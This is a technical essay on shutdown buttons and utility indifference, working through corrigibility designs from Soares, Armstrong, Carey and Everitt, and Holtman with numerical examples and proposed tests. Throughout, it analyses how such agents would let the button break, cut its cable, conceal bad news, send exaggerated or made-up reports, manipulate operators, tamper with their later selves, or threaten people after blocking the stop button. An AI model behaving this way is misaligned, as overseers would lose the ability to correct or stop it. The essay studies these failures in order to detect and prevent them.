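Overseers can only stop an agent in time if the button works and they know when to press it. Soares and colleagues included both in their definition of a corrigible agent, one that cooperates with outside correction. Such an agent tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably assists them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as the shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least tells the programmers. When the agent builds new systems or rewrites its own code, it preserves the programmers' ability to stop it.

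An agent with the compensation term expects the same utility whether or not the overseers press the button, so it gains nothing from a working button. Theorem 6 in the same paper shows how little the agent will give up to keep the button working.

### What the agent will pay to stay able to stop

Write v_N(a) for E[U_N | unpressed; a], which is what the agent expects from an action if the button stays unpressed. Write v_S(a) for E[U_S | pressed; a], which is what it expects under the shutdown utility after a press. Now take two first actions, a and b, with

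v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε and v_S(b) − v_S(a) = δ

where ε and δ are both positive. Action a is slightly better for the task, and action b leaves the agent, or something it has built, better able to stop. According to Theorem 6, the agent prefers a, however small ε is and however large δ is.

Because of the earlier cancellation, E[U; a] = v_N(a) for every first action. So E[U; a] − E[U; b] = v_N(a) − v_N(b) = ε, which is positive, and δ doesn't appear.

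Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include code that safely stops the machines when the overseers press the button. Suppose writing this code lowers U_N from 100 to 99.9, and U_S is 1,000 lower if the machines keep moving after a press.

| | With the halting code | Without it |
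|---|---|---|
| U_N if the button stays unpressed | 99.9 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation term | 99.9 − 0 = 99.9 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99.9 | 100 |

Subtracting −1,000 adds 1,000 to the compensation term, which fully offsets the agent's loss from the runaway machines. The bonus part of the term also rises by 0.1, so the agent gains 0.1 overall even if the overseers press the button and the cranes keep swinging. Arbital concludes that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function.

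The same reasoning applies to the agent's own shutdown routine. If the routine takes up memory that the task could use, an agent that can rewrite itself will delete the routine. The agent might keep a routine that takes nothing away from the task, since it would be indifferent between keeping and deleting it, but few safety measures meet that condition.

An agent built on the causal design also leaves out the halting code, because its score contains no U_S. Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. The random-event design doesn't, at least in the form that corrects the utility only after a press. That design scores every press as though the signal had failed, so code that responds to a working signal adds nothing to the score.

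The failure is hard to remove because the designers asked for a maximizer of U_N, and a true maximizer would take the extra 0.1. Soares and colleagues see a tension between this demand and the demand about helpers and successors, and ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its ability to shut down. That effort needs a limit, because otherwise the agent could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it would shut down if asked.

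### Three kinds of message

An agent can tell its overseers many things, but for this purpose we need only three kinds of message:

- A breakdown report tells the overseers that the button doesn't work.
- A warning tells them something that would lead them to press it.
- A request for help tells them something that would lead them to improve the agent's work.

An agent with the causal design gains nothing by reporting a broken button, because it counts only cases where the button stays up, whether or not the button works. It also gains nothing by warning its overseers, since the press that would follow has no effect in those cases. It can gain a lot by asking for help, because help raises U_N while the button is up.

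The same message can be a warning or a request for help, depending on how the overseers respond. Suppose the agent finds a fault in its plan that will do 100 units of damage. If the overseers would send an engineer to fix it, telling them is worth 100 to the agent. If they would press the button instead, telling them is worth zero, because the agent evaluates that outcome as if the plan went ahead anyway. If they are equally likely to do either, telling them is worth 50.

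Sending any message takes some time and attention. If reporting a breakdown or warning its overseers would set back the agent's work even slightly, the agent stays silent. It isn't hiding anything, and it would answer questions truthfully if lying gained it nothing.

An agent that often asks for help will report many of its own mistakes, so overseers may overrate its candour and conclude that it would also report the mistakes that ought to get it shut down. A fair test uses a fact that the overseers can respond to only by stopping the agent, and requires the agent to give up a little of what it values to report that fact. If it gives up nothing, the agent has no preference between reporting and staying silent, and may report for no particular reason.

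A warning is worth nothing to the agent only if the overseers give up when the button fails. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* considers overseers who push the button, see that it hasn't gone down, and try to stop the AI with bombs instead. The bombs reduce U_N, and the causal design counts exactly the cases in which the button stays up. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the overseers from reaching that point, for example by manipulating them psychologically. A warning would then harm the agent, because overseers who never want to press the button never discover that it is stuck.

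### What the conditional design reports and what it hides

The conditional design isn't neutral in the same way. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 under U_N. If the overseers receive no report, they press the button with probability 0.1 in either case. An unpressed button is then no evidence about the project's worth, so the agent values the project at 5.

Now suppose the agent can arrange for the overseers to receive a report only if the project is going badly, and that this raises the chance of a press in the bad case to 0.9. The good case and an unpressed button have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The bad case and an unpressed button have a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The agent's score is

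(0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) / (0.45 + 0.05) = 9

The agent would give up as much as 4 to have the report sent. This is managing the news, as with the arm that presses the button after a coin lands tails, except that here the overseers press the button and the agent's behavior looks conscientious.

The designers distrust U_N, however, and sometimes a project that is going well by U_N is going badly for people. A building agent might score highly by finishing houses quickly because it skips the inspections. Suppose the overseers would press with probability 0.9 if they learned that the project was going well in this sense, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If the agent discloses the truth, its score is

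(0.05 × 10 + 0.45 × 0) / (0.05 + 0.45) = 1

It would therefore pay up to 4 to conceal how the project is going.

The table compares these scores with those of other designs. The first row is for an ordinary maximizer of U_N, which gets nothing from the project after a press. The last row assumes that overseers cut the power whenever they press the button and the agent keeps running, which also leaves the project worth nothing.

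| | No report | Report if going badly | Report if going well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximizer of U_N | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional design | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Causal design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Random-event design | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Causal or random-event design, if overseers cut the power | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In this example, the conditional design would give up as much to conceal good results as an ordinary maximizer that has not been made indifferent to shutdown. The causal and random-event designs have no reason to conceal anything until the overseers have a second way to stop them, such as cutting the power. They then behave like the ordinary maximizer, because they act as if the button will fail and the overseers will cut the power. This result is awkward because a careful overseer would want a backup.

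Under the conditional design, the agent warns its overseers when U_N matches their view of what is bad, and withholds information when it doesn't, which is mainly when they need a shutdown button. A reader commenting on Thornley's theorems argues that an agent should preserve the causal link between bad outcomes and a button press, rather than any particular probability of a press. By that standard, the conditional design strengthens the link for outcomes that are bad under U_N and weakens it for outcomes that are bad only for people.

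#### Exaggeration and timing

Under the conditional design, a report's value to the agent doesn't depend on whether it is true. Suppose an exaggerated report about a failing project would raise the chance of a press from 0.9 to 0.99. The score becomes 4.5 / 0.455, or about 9.89, so the agent would give up as much as 0.89 to send the exaggerated report. It would give up just as much to send a completely made-up report with the same effect, as long as the overseers received it only when the project was failing.

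The agent also has to arrange the report before it knows how the project is going, for instance by connecting a gauge to the overseers' desk. Suppose instead that it learns of the failure itself before they decide whether to press. What it does next depends on the compensation term:

- If the term is recalculated from what the agent now knows, the project is worth 0 whether or not the overseers press, and the agent won't pay to tell them.
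- If the term stays as it was at the start, a press still brings the original bonus, while carrying on brings 0. The agent then wants to be stopped, and may do damage if a report isn't enough.

A tester who sees the agent install an honest gauge shouldn't infer that it will speak up when it discovers bad news for itself.

#### A button that breaks

Under the conditional design, the effect of a broken button depends on where the break is. If it is between the button and the machinery, the button still goes down when the overseers push it, so an unpressed button is as good a sign as before. The agent therefore gains nothing by repairing it, as in Theorem 6.

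If the button jams, it stays unpressed whatever the overseers want, so an unpressed button is no longer evidence of anything. In the running example, the agent then acts on the true 30 percent chance of a fault in its plan. If a fault loses it 100, it expects to lose 30. With a working button it expects to lose only 4.3, so it would give up as much as 25.7 to get the button repaired. This does not contradict Theorem 6, because the ε in that theorem is a difference between conditional expectations, and the repair raises the agent's conditional expectation.

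The same motive can work against the overseers. Suppose they press the button with probability 0.9 when the building project goes well as measured by U_N, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 with a working button and 5 with a jammed one, so it would give up as many as 4 points to leave the button jammed. A tester therefore has to try both kinds of break, and has to try the jammed button with overseers who approve of what U_N rewards and with overseers who don't.

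### Carey and Everitt's definitions and results

Carey and Everitt turn the informal requirements of 2015 into conditions that someone can check from an agent's behaviour. Their model has a human's request to stop or carry on in place of the button, and it includes the true utility of the outcome for the human, with zero as a neutral level. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

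- **Obedience.** If an intervention sets the request to "stop", the agent and everything it has built shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping has a higher expected utility for them than carrying on. The agent has to ensure that this is so.
- **Caution.** The expected utility of shutting the agent down is never below zero.

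A weaker version requires obedience only to requests that actually occur. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent has non-negative expected utility for the human. When stopping is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. On average, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always stopping is at least zero.

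Obedience covers keeping the button working. This includes stopping the heavy machinery, because a shutdown counts only if the agent's helpers stop too. Vigilance concerns the overseers, who can be vigilant without being well informed. Suppose a project is equally likely to do people 14 units of good or 12 units of harm, and the overseers can't tell which. Continuing is worth 1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so they are vigilant even if they never press the button. If the agent told them which case they were in, they would stop the harmful projects and the average would rise to 7. An agent can therefore satisfy the definition while withholding information worth an average of 6 to people.

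Carey and Everitt acknowledge a related gap. If an agent cured cancer but also manipulated people into giving it more computing power, a vigilant human would let it continue because the good would outweigh the harm.

They still regard the definition as strict, and prove that if either obedience or vigilance can lapse, a guarantee is lost, because under some human preferences people would have done better to shut the agent down. An alternative is an agent that works out for itself when it should stop. One such agent in their paper reaches the right outcome by manipulating the human into giving the wrong instruction and then doing the opposite. It does badly if the human simply wants it to obey.

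#### Indifference without an informed overseer

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, the conditional design, produces a weakly shutdown instructable agent if the shutdown penalty is large enough and certain conditions hold. The result assumes that the first action leaves the agent able to obey, and that every first-step policy the agent might favour already ensures vigilance. The proof thus assumes a sufficiently informed overseer and a working shutdown apparatus, and shows only that an agent with both will stop when asked.

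Their counterexample drops the assumption about vigilance. An AI can either manipulate its human operator or leave them alone. The operator is as likely to want a shutdown as not. If left alone, they ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one, but if manipulated, they may fail to ask. The AI's normal utility includes a small reward for manipulation.

Suppose people want the AI to shut down half the time. They gain 1 if it carries on when they want it to and lose 4 if it carries on when they don't. Without manipulation, their expected utility is 0.5. If manipulation makes them miss half of the shutdowns they need, it falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, so they would be better off with no AI. The AI gets 1 for running and 0.01 for manipulating. If the button is not pressed, it gets 1.01 by manipulating the operator and 1 by leaving the operator alone, so it manipulates, even though it obeys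 every request it then receives.

The AI manipulates people because the task rewards it. The missed shutdowns are a side effect, since the AI is indifferent to being shut down. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Flattery that holds people's attention could also discourage them from leaving. Indifference removes one incentive to mislead the overseers, but every other incentive in U_N remains.

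#### Adding back a shutdown term

Unlike the causal design, Carey and Everitt's "causal indifference" also scores what happens with the button set to "pressed". With equal weights, including the code that halts the heavy machinery scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9, and leaving it out scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent writes the code. Their result for this rule therefore requires only that some obedient policy exists, and the agent finds it. The agent also obeys in the stronger sense, which includes requests that would never occur.

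However, setting the button to "pressed" in the shutdown term bypasses whatever normally pushes it down. The agent therefore has a reason to repair a break between the button and the machinery, but not to free a jammed button or warn its overseers. Carey and Everitt still have to assume vigilance, and in their counterexample a causally indifferent agent chooses the same manipulative policy as a utility-indifferent one. The missing incentives would have to come from designs that reward an agent for keeping its overseers informed.

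### Is it enough not to resist?

A defender of indifference can reply that it was meant to remove resistance, not to make the agent help. Armstrong wanted an AI that wouldn't bother to seize the explosives. He argued that seizing them is an extra step, so an AI that values being blown up as much as succeeding will choose the simpler plan. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't resist when authorized people try to change its goals. Thornley's three requirements don't mention warnings either.

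The reply is reasonable for warnings, provided the agent only stays silent. Few machines report reasons to turn them off, and overseers can learn about a project from inspections, logs and other people. They have to gather this information themselves, but an agent built to the causal design doesn't obstruct them as long as the button is their only way to stop it.

However, an agent that gives up 4 units of utility to keep its overseers from learning why they should press the button is resisting shutdown, even though it would accept the press itself. The conditional design conceals the reason in this way, and the other two do so if the overseers have a backup, so the reply doesn't help the designs in these cases.

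It is also a weak defence of neglecting the button. In another statement of the problem, Thornley requires a useful agent to leave the button "operational and within our control". Arbital's requirement is stronger, since the AI must approve of its shutdown function and add one if it noticed that it had none. An indifferent agent won't sabotage the button to avoid a press, but it may cut the button's cable while digging a trench if the shortest route runs through it. Armstrong's argument about extra steps applies here too, since going round the cable is an extra step.

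The overseers can lose far more than the agent gains. In the running example, they catch a faulty plan with probability 0.27. If a press would prevent 100 of damage each time, the cable is worth 27 to them on average, yet any of the three designs would cut it to save 0.1. Armstrong warned of a similar danger, that an AI that redesigns itself might undermine the point of indifference even if it kept an indifferent utility function.

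Overseers who accept the reply therefore have to maintain the button themselves. Indifference makes this easier in one respect, because the agent doesn't object to drills. They can press the button on an ordinary day and see whether everything stops. But the agent won't have prepared for the drill, so they need to keep people clear of the cranes. They also need to repeat the drill whenever the agent adds a machine, because the new machine may ignore the button.

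## Checking the agent's choices against its own world model

The indifferent agent's world model correctly puts the chance of a press at 0.305. An overseer who has watched the agent bet against a press, start a long project after an alarm and cut through the button's cable might still conclude that nobody has told it about the button. We could say that the agent disbelieves in the press, because it plans with a probability of zero, or that it expects a press about three times in ten and doesn't care what happens after one. The difference matters to overseers because an agent with a false belief might refuse to accept a press when it comes, and the error might spread to its other beliefs. An agent that merely doesn't care should have neither problem.

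### What choices can reveal

Choices alone can't settle the question, because a maximizer's scores depend only on probability multiplied by utility. Let p(s) be the probability of a state s, and let u_s be the agent's utility function in that state. Now take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and rescale the utility in each state to

(p(s) / q(s)) × u_s

Multiplying this by q(s) gives p(s) × u_s again, so every action keeps its old score. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses this proof to show that choices reveal someone's probabilities only if we assume their utility function is the same in every state. The statistician Leonard Savage made that assumption in his 1954 theory, which derives probabilities from choices. When the economist Robert Aumann challenged it by letter, Savage admitted that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until something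 better turned up.

In Tsakas's example, a paralysed man may recover within a year, and his wife is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10 percent. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers and can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies a chance of about 18 percent.

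The agent that gives a press a fixed weight of 0.25 can be interpreted in the same two ways. As long as its actions don't affect the chance of a press, it chooses exactly like an agent that uses the true probability of 0.305 but multiplies utilities after a press by 0.82 and all other utilities by 1.08.

The rescaling doesn't work for a probability of zero, but the ambiguity is even greater in that case. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but if she died, nothing would matter to him, including money. He will therefore bet on her survival at any odds, as if her death were impossible. In Baccelli's terms, a person bets the same way whether an event is "cognitively null", meaning they give it no probability, or "conatively null", meaning nothing they could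 gain or lose in it matters to them.

The conditional design treats a press as null in this sense when it picks its first action. For example, suppose a bet wins 1 if the button stays unpressed and loses 1,000 if it is pressed. An agent that disbelieves in the press values the bet at 1. An agent with accurate beliefs and a fixed utility after a press values it at 0.695 × 1. Both accept the bet, and would still accept it if the possible loss were a million.

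#### Attempts to separate the two

Drèze describes two ways to separate probability from utility. One is to watch what people do to change an event's probability, and the other is to watch how they respond to new information. In his example, a sailor about to cross the Atlantic can take on a crew, which makes a storm less likely to break the mast, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. The sailor's choices about both reveal more about his probabilities and utilities than his bets alone.

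Neither method works on the conditional design before a press. An agent with a fixed utility after a press would reveal its belief by tampering with the button, but the compensation term varies with the action so that changing the chance of a press gains the agent nothing in itself. New information doesn't help either, since the agent ignores alarms just as a disbeliever would. In a paper on people who can influence the events they bet on, Baccelli (2019) concludes that such influence isn't enough in general to reveal beliefs. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that it isn't always necessary, but also that expected utility maximizers, which include all the agents considered here, are more exposed to the problem than other decision makers.

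Another approach uses what someone would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds choices under a hypothetical probability distribution to the person's actual choices and requires the two sets to be consistent. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of that distribution, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Baccelli notes that it's also unclear what observable behaviour a hypothetical preference corresponds to.

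Designers can avoid the second difficulty if the agent's world model is separate from its planner. They can copy the agent, set the probability of a press to 0.9 in the copy's world model, and offer the copy the button bet. An ordinary maximizer of U_N whose only flaw was a false belief would value the bet at 0.1 − 900 = −899.9 and refuse. The conditional design still values it at 1, because the probability of a press cancels out of its score. This test shows that the fault lies in what the agent counts, so correcting its beliefs wouldn't help.

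If designers can't separate the world model from the planner, they can adapt Tsakas's method, which uses a second event as a proxy. For example, the paralysed man could be in a drug trial, with a known 50 percent chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which he got. Her bets on whether he got the drug therefore show how likely she thinks that is if he recovers and if he doesn't. We can use those two probabilities and the known 50 percent to calculate how likely she thinks he is to recover.

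For the button, suppose the overseers toss a fair coin in secret. Heads brings in a strict reviewer, who presses the button 41 percent of the time, and tails a lenient one, who presses it 20 percent of the time. The agent knows all this, so its forecast of a press is still 0.305. Before the review, testers offer it a bet on heads that they will refund after a press. The conditional design prices heads at 0.5 × 0.59 / 0.695 = 0.4245. In another run, they wait until a reviewer has pressed the button and then offer a bet on the same coin. If U_S counts the winnings, the agent now prices heads at 0.5 × 0.41 / 0.305 = 0.6721. The two prices, weighted by the agent's probability of each case, must average 0.5, so its probability of a press is

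(0.5 − 0.4245) / (0.6721 − 0.4245) ≈ 0.305

The testers have recovered the world model's forecast only from choices the agent makes after the off switch is pressed. Before a press, the agent will accept any price for a bet that pays only after one, so its choices about such bets don't reveal the forecast.

### The dispute over planted beliefs

Armstrong's readers argued about the same question when he proposed a question-answering AI that gets utility only if a random event erases its answer before anyone can read it. Such an AI has no reason to manipulate its readers. One reader objected that the design gives the AI a false belief, because it acts as if erasure were certain when erasure is very rare. Armstrong replied, "I am not planting false beliefs." The AI predicts that people will almost certainly read its answer, but it gets no utility in the worlds where they do.

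A second reader argued that this reply did little to help Armstrong's case. If the method makes the AI behave as if it believed something, the AI must also behave as if it had drawn the conclusions that follow from that belief. If it sees people acting on an answer that it treats as erased, it should act as if some unknown process had let them read the answer, and it might start writing for those readers.

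Armstrong accepted this for the time after the AI sees such evidence. Before then, the unknown process is very unlikely even if the answer has been erased, so it hardly affects what the AI does. He would switch the AI off before it could see the evidence. The two agreed in the end, though the reader had shown that, even under the preference reading, an AI that runs for long enough can still make the strange inferences of the belief reading.

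The discussion also produced a useful test for weights other than zero. Suppose an AI starts out thinking that a fair coin lands heads two times in three. As it learns more about the coin, its probability for heads moves towards one half. A second AI has accurate beliefs but gets double the reward in worlds where the coin lands heads. Its weights are 2 × 0.5 for heads and 1 × 0.5 for tails, so it also bets as if heads had a probability of two thirds. However, no amount of evidence about the coin changes how it bets.

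Testers can therefore give an agent evidence and watch its betting odds. If the odds move towards the correct ones, the agent had a mistaken belief. If they stay wrong by the same factor, the distortion is in its utility. The test can't tell these two kinds of agent apart when the weight is zero, because the odds stay at zero for both.

### What a literal false belief does

Armstrong also imagined an agent that starts out assigning zero probability to President Kennedy ever being assassinated. If it ran Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would send the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it would conclude that the films were fake and the body was a double's, and it would look for the conspirators.

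No conspirator confesses, and every new document supports the official account. The agent can't raise its probability of an assassination above zero, but it can change its mind about how careful the conspiracy is. Suppose it starts 99 percent sure that the conspiracy is careless, so that each new piece of evidence has an even chance of exposing it, and 1 percent sure that the conspiracy is perfect. After 7 pieces of evidence that all fit an assassination, the probability of a perfect conspiracy is about 56 percent. After 14, it is above 99 percent. The agent's probability that the next piece will also fit rises from 50.5 percent at the start to 78 percent after 7 pieces and more than 99 percent after 14.

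Armstrong thinks that if the agent investigates thoroughly enough, it may give up on conspiracies and decide that Oswald missed and that Kennedy's head exploded at the same moment from an unrelated natural cause. By then, the agent predicts the future almost exactly as everyone else does, and its one false belief is about the past and no longer makes a difference.

A false belief about a shutdown button would do harm at the start of this process. Suppose the sensor that detects a press gives a false reading once in a million reviews. When it reports a press, an agent with an accurate world model is almost certain that the overseers have pressed the button. An agent that literally gives a press zero probability concludes that the sensor is faulty and keeps working. More evidence would only lead it to refine its explanation of how the overseers are fooling it. An agent with the compensation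 term avoids this problem because it accepts that the press has happened and switches to U_S.

However, caring only about some worlds has its own danger. One of Armstrong's readers considered an AI that knows about the assassination but has constant utility in every world where it happened. If this AI saw even a tiny chance of changing the past, it might try very hard to do so despite having accurate beliefs, because the few worlds that count for it include those where the attempt succeeds.

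### Keeping the past intact with a random event

An agent that supposes the overseers won't press its button also revises its view of earlier events, such as whether its plan has a fault. Armstrong wanted a supposition that would change the agent's view of the future but not of the past. His device, which he called a false thermodynamic miracle, sends a signal down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always arrives intact. The miracle is the very rare event in which the gas molecules happen to erase the signal and replace it with a random one.

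In his example, the signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. The first AI has a constant utility in every world without a miracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke later proved a theorem about constant rewards, which implies that the first AI acts as if a miracle were certain, provided that it can't make one more likely. A random 100-digit signal matches the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off, even though it correctly forecasts that the second will almost certainly come on.

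The code then arrives as expected. The first AI now counts only the worlds in which the gas erased the code and by chance replaced it with an identical one. It therefore starts acting as if the second AI is on, which is true, and reverses its earlier plans.

The first AI knew all along that it would probably reverse its plans, but it didn't prepare for this because doing so would sacrifice something in nearly every world that counts. Let ε be the probability of a miracle. Worlds in which the AI reverses its plans have a total probability of almost 1, but only ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of that counts. Worlds in which it never reverses them have a total probability of slightly less than ε, and all of that counts.

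The supposition doesn't change what the agent believes about the past, because nothing before the signal has any bearing on how the molecules will move. But an AI that could predict the gas would treat a miracle as evidence about earlier conditions, which would put it in the same position as the Kennedy agent. Armstrong also warned designers to consider how people would react to a real miracle, since the AI will plan for their reactions.

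One reader made the more basic objection that an AI of this kind will give up anything in worlds without a miracle for a small gain in worlds with one. Its overseers almost certainly live in a world without a miracle, so they bear the loss from every such trade.

### Two world models side by side

Holtman's counterfactual planning makes the split between belief and choice explicit in the agent's structure. The agent learns a model of the world from its recorded observations, then deliberately changes that model to get the planning world in which it chooses its actions. Improving the learned model makes the agent's forecasts better but doesn't remove the changes.

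In the design with an emergency stop button, the agent's operating mode is either "go" or "stop". In the real world, pressing the button sets the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent does nothing. The planning world has no such mode. People there can still press the button, but the agent carries on, so it gains nothing by preventing a press. Holtman adds two automatic stops that are also missing from the planning world. One halts the agent after a set time, and the other if its expected utility in the planning world rises suspiciously high.

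In this planning world, a press has its true probability but no effect. The as-if probabilities for the running example are therefore the same as in the random-event design, with 0.305 for a press, 0.30 for a fault and zero for an effective shutdown. From this we can predict that Holtman's agent would refuse the button bet but accept a bet on whether a shutdown takes effect.

Holtman also describes an agent with a terminal through which people can replace its reward function. An earlier version, built with indifference methods, had a complicated balancing term in its reward. The later version drops this term and instead plans in a world where future inputs from the terminal change nothing, but it behaves exactly the same. This illustrates the ambiguity between belief and preference, since a designer can get the same behaviour by changing either what the agent values or the world it plans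 for.

Holtman rejects the argument that a clever enough agent would notice that its stop button limits its reward and remove the button. The reward function in that argument belongs to the agent in the planning world, where the button does nothing. We can still treat the real agent as a rational maximizer by assigning it a reward of 1 whenever it follows its policy. But any behaviour can be made rational this way, so calling the agent rational doesn't help us predict what it will do.

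These agents therefore don't hold a false belief about the off switch, but before it is pressed, they choose as if they did. The following checks compare the agents' choices with their world models.

### Ask for a forecast, then pay for one

Suppose testers ask the agent for the probability r that the overseers will press the button, and keep the answer sealed until after the review so that it can't influence them. They pay the agent according to a quadratic score,

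1 − (r − x)²

where x is 1 after a press and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary maximizer with probability p, the expected score is highest when r = p, so this payment encourages honest forecasts.

If the score counts in U_N, the conditional design maximizes the score's expected value given that the button is unpressed. In that case x is 0 and the score is 1 − r², which is highest when r = 0.

| Report | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed | True expected score | Value to the agent |
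|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.305 | 0.907 | 0.517 | 0.788 | 0.907 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.695 | 1 |

The agent reports zero and would give up as much as 0.093 to avoid reporting 0.305. Counting the score in U_S as well wouldn't help, because the compensation term cancels whatever the agent gains or loses after a press. If asked about a fault in its plan under the same scoring rule, the agent would report 0.043. Baccelli notes that scoring rules also fail this way for people whose utility depends on the event they are forecasting.

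An agent with the causal design also reports a probability of zero for a press, but it correctly reports 0.305 when asked whether the overseers will *try* to press. An agent with the random-event design reports 0.305 for both the press and the attempt, and zero for an effective shutdown. An agent that gives a press a fixed weight of 0.25 reports 0.25 for a press, as long as the score counts equally in both of its utility functions.

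A rewarded forecast reveals the agent's as-if probability, so testers have to get the true forecast another way. Asking without a reward isn't reliable, since an agent with nothing at stake has no reason to prefer the honest answer. Testers do better to read the probability directly from the world model, or to train a separate forecaster that makes no other choices. A gap between this number and the rewarded report is the sign of failure. If the overseers press the off switch in about 305 of 1,000 reviews and the agent still reports a probability of zero when rewarded, its planner is leaving out cases that its world model includes.

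### Compare the agent with its later self

The compensation term depends on the agent's expectations, which change as it learns, so designers have to decide whether to recalculate the term. Arbital argues that recalculation leads to one of two failures.

Suppose that in the morning an agent expects 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S, so its compensation term is 100. At noon it will get either good news, which raises its expected value under U_N to 160, or bad news, which lowers it to 40. The two are equally likely, and the chance that the button is pressed in the afternoon is 0.305 either way. If the agent recalculates the term at noon, it will be indifferent to the button all afternoon, because a press and carrying on will both be worth 160 after good news and 40 after bad news.

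In the morning, however, the agent values a later press at 100 whatever the news is. It would therefore like its later self to get the button pressed after bad news and to prevent a press after good news:

| | After good news | After bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button to the overseers | 141.7 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Control the button from the morning | 160 | 100 | 130 |

An agent that is indifferent at every moment can still have a strong reason to tamper with its future. The morning agent, for example, would give up as much as 30 to take control of the button away from its later self and the overseers. It might build a device that responds to the news, or change its own code so that it can't recalculate the term.

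Designers can remove this conflict by having the agent count the recalculated terms in advance. In the morning, the agent values a later press at 160 or 40, depending on the news, and gains nothing by controlling the button. But as Arbital points out, it then disregards U_S, for the same reason that the agent on the construction project leaves out the halting code.

The remaining option is to fix the term in the morning and never change it. The agent then agrees with its later self and cares about U_S, but it isn't indifferent to the button once it gets the news.

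To test for the first failure, designers can offer the agent a way to bind itself, such as a lock on its own code, and see what it will give up to get the lock. To test for the second, they can vary how much harm a project would do after the off switch is pressed. If the agent makes the same choice whether the harm is 10 or a million, it is ignoring U_S.

A change of plan isn't by itself a sign of failure. The AI in the miracle example expects to reverse its plans and would do nothing to prevent the reversal.

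### Look at what the agent has left undone

When the overseers press the button, the agent can update its beliefs in the normal way, because its world model gave the press a probability of 0.305 even though the agent acted as if that probability were zero. After updating, it puts the probability of a fault in its plan at 0.885. It then maximizes U_S from whatever position its earlier choices have left it in.

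The agent gave no weight to the moment of shutdown when it made those choices. It may be holding a girder that it can't put down safely, have no handover notes, have machines that ignore the button, and owe penalties on contracts that were bets against its own shutdown. An agent with the conditional design has probably also skipped the test that would have found the fault.

The agent's valuation of that test rises abruptly at the press. Suppose a fault does 100 units of damage, a test could still prevent it, and U_S counts the damage. The conditional design values the test at 4.3 just before the press and at 88.5 just after, about twenty times as much. An ordinary maximizer that learned of the press at the same moment would go from 30 to 88.5, because the news only triples the chance of a fault. The rest of the agent's jump comes from its switch from as-if probabilities to its world model.

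An agent built with the random-event design values the test correctly before the off switch is pressed, so a tester who looked only at the test would find nothing wrong, even though the agent has neglected the girder and the handover notes.

Testers can check whether the agent's choices follow its forecasts before anyone presses the off switch. They can give the agent growing evidence that a press is coming while they read the forecast from its world model. If the forecast climbs from 30 to 80 percent and the agent lifts another girder without arranging a way to lower it, its choices aren't following its forecasts. A drill tests whether the agent accepts the press at all. If the agent responds by checking the sensor or continuing to work, it may have a literal false belief, which is a more serious fault.

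### Add up the weight on the actual world

We can check the suspicion raised on Arbital that the do() rule gives the actual world little or no weight by listing what the overseers do alongside what happens to the button. The last column is for the rule that covers both states of the button and weights a press at its true probability of 0.305.

| | World model | Causal design | Both states, weight 0.305 on a press |
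|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers push, button goes down | 0.305 | 0 | 0.093 |
| Nobody pushes, button stays up | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| Overseers push, button stays up | 0 | 0.305 | 0.212 |
| Nobody pushes, button goes down | 0 | 0 | 0.212 |

Only the first two rows can happen. The causal design gives them a total weight of 0.695, with none of it on the row where the overseers shut the agent down. The rule with both states gives them 0.576. This weight is moderate for one review but shrinks quickly if the agent plans for many. Over ten independent reviews, the weight on histories in which the button always does what the overseers intend is 0.576¹⁰, or about 0.4 percent. Over a hundred, it is about 10⁻²⁴.

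A low weight doesn't have to cause bad choices, as the mechanism with the hidden die showed. It can do so only if the impossible histories reward different actions from the possible ones.

People in the agent's planning world react to what they see there, and their reactions can affect what the agent does in the real world. In Holtman's simulations of the terminal design, people in the planning world discover that their terminal no longer works and physically attack the agent. The agent therefore prepares for an attack in the real world, where the terminal works and nobody has a reason to attack. Holtman also describes a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening people until they help it. Its threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button, so it may do that even though the button has no effect on it in the planning world.

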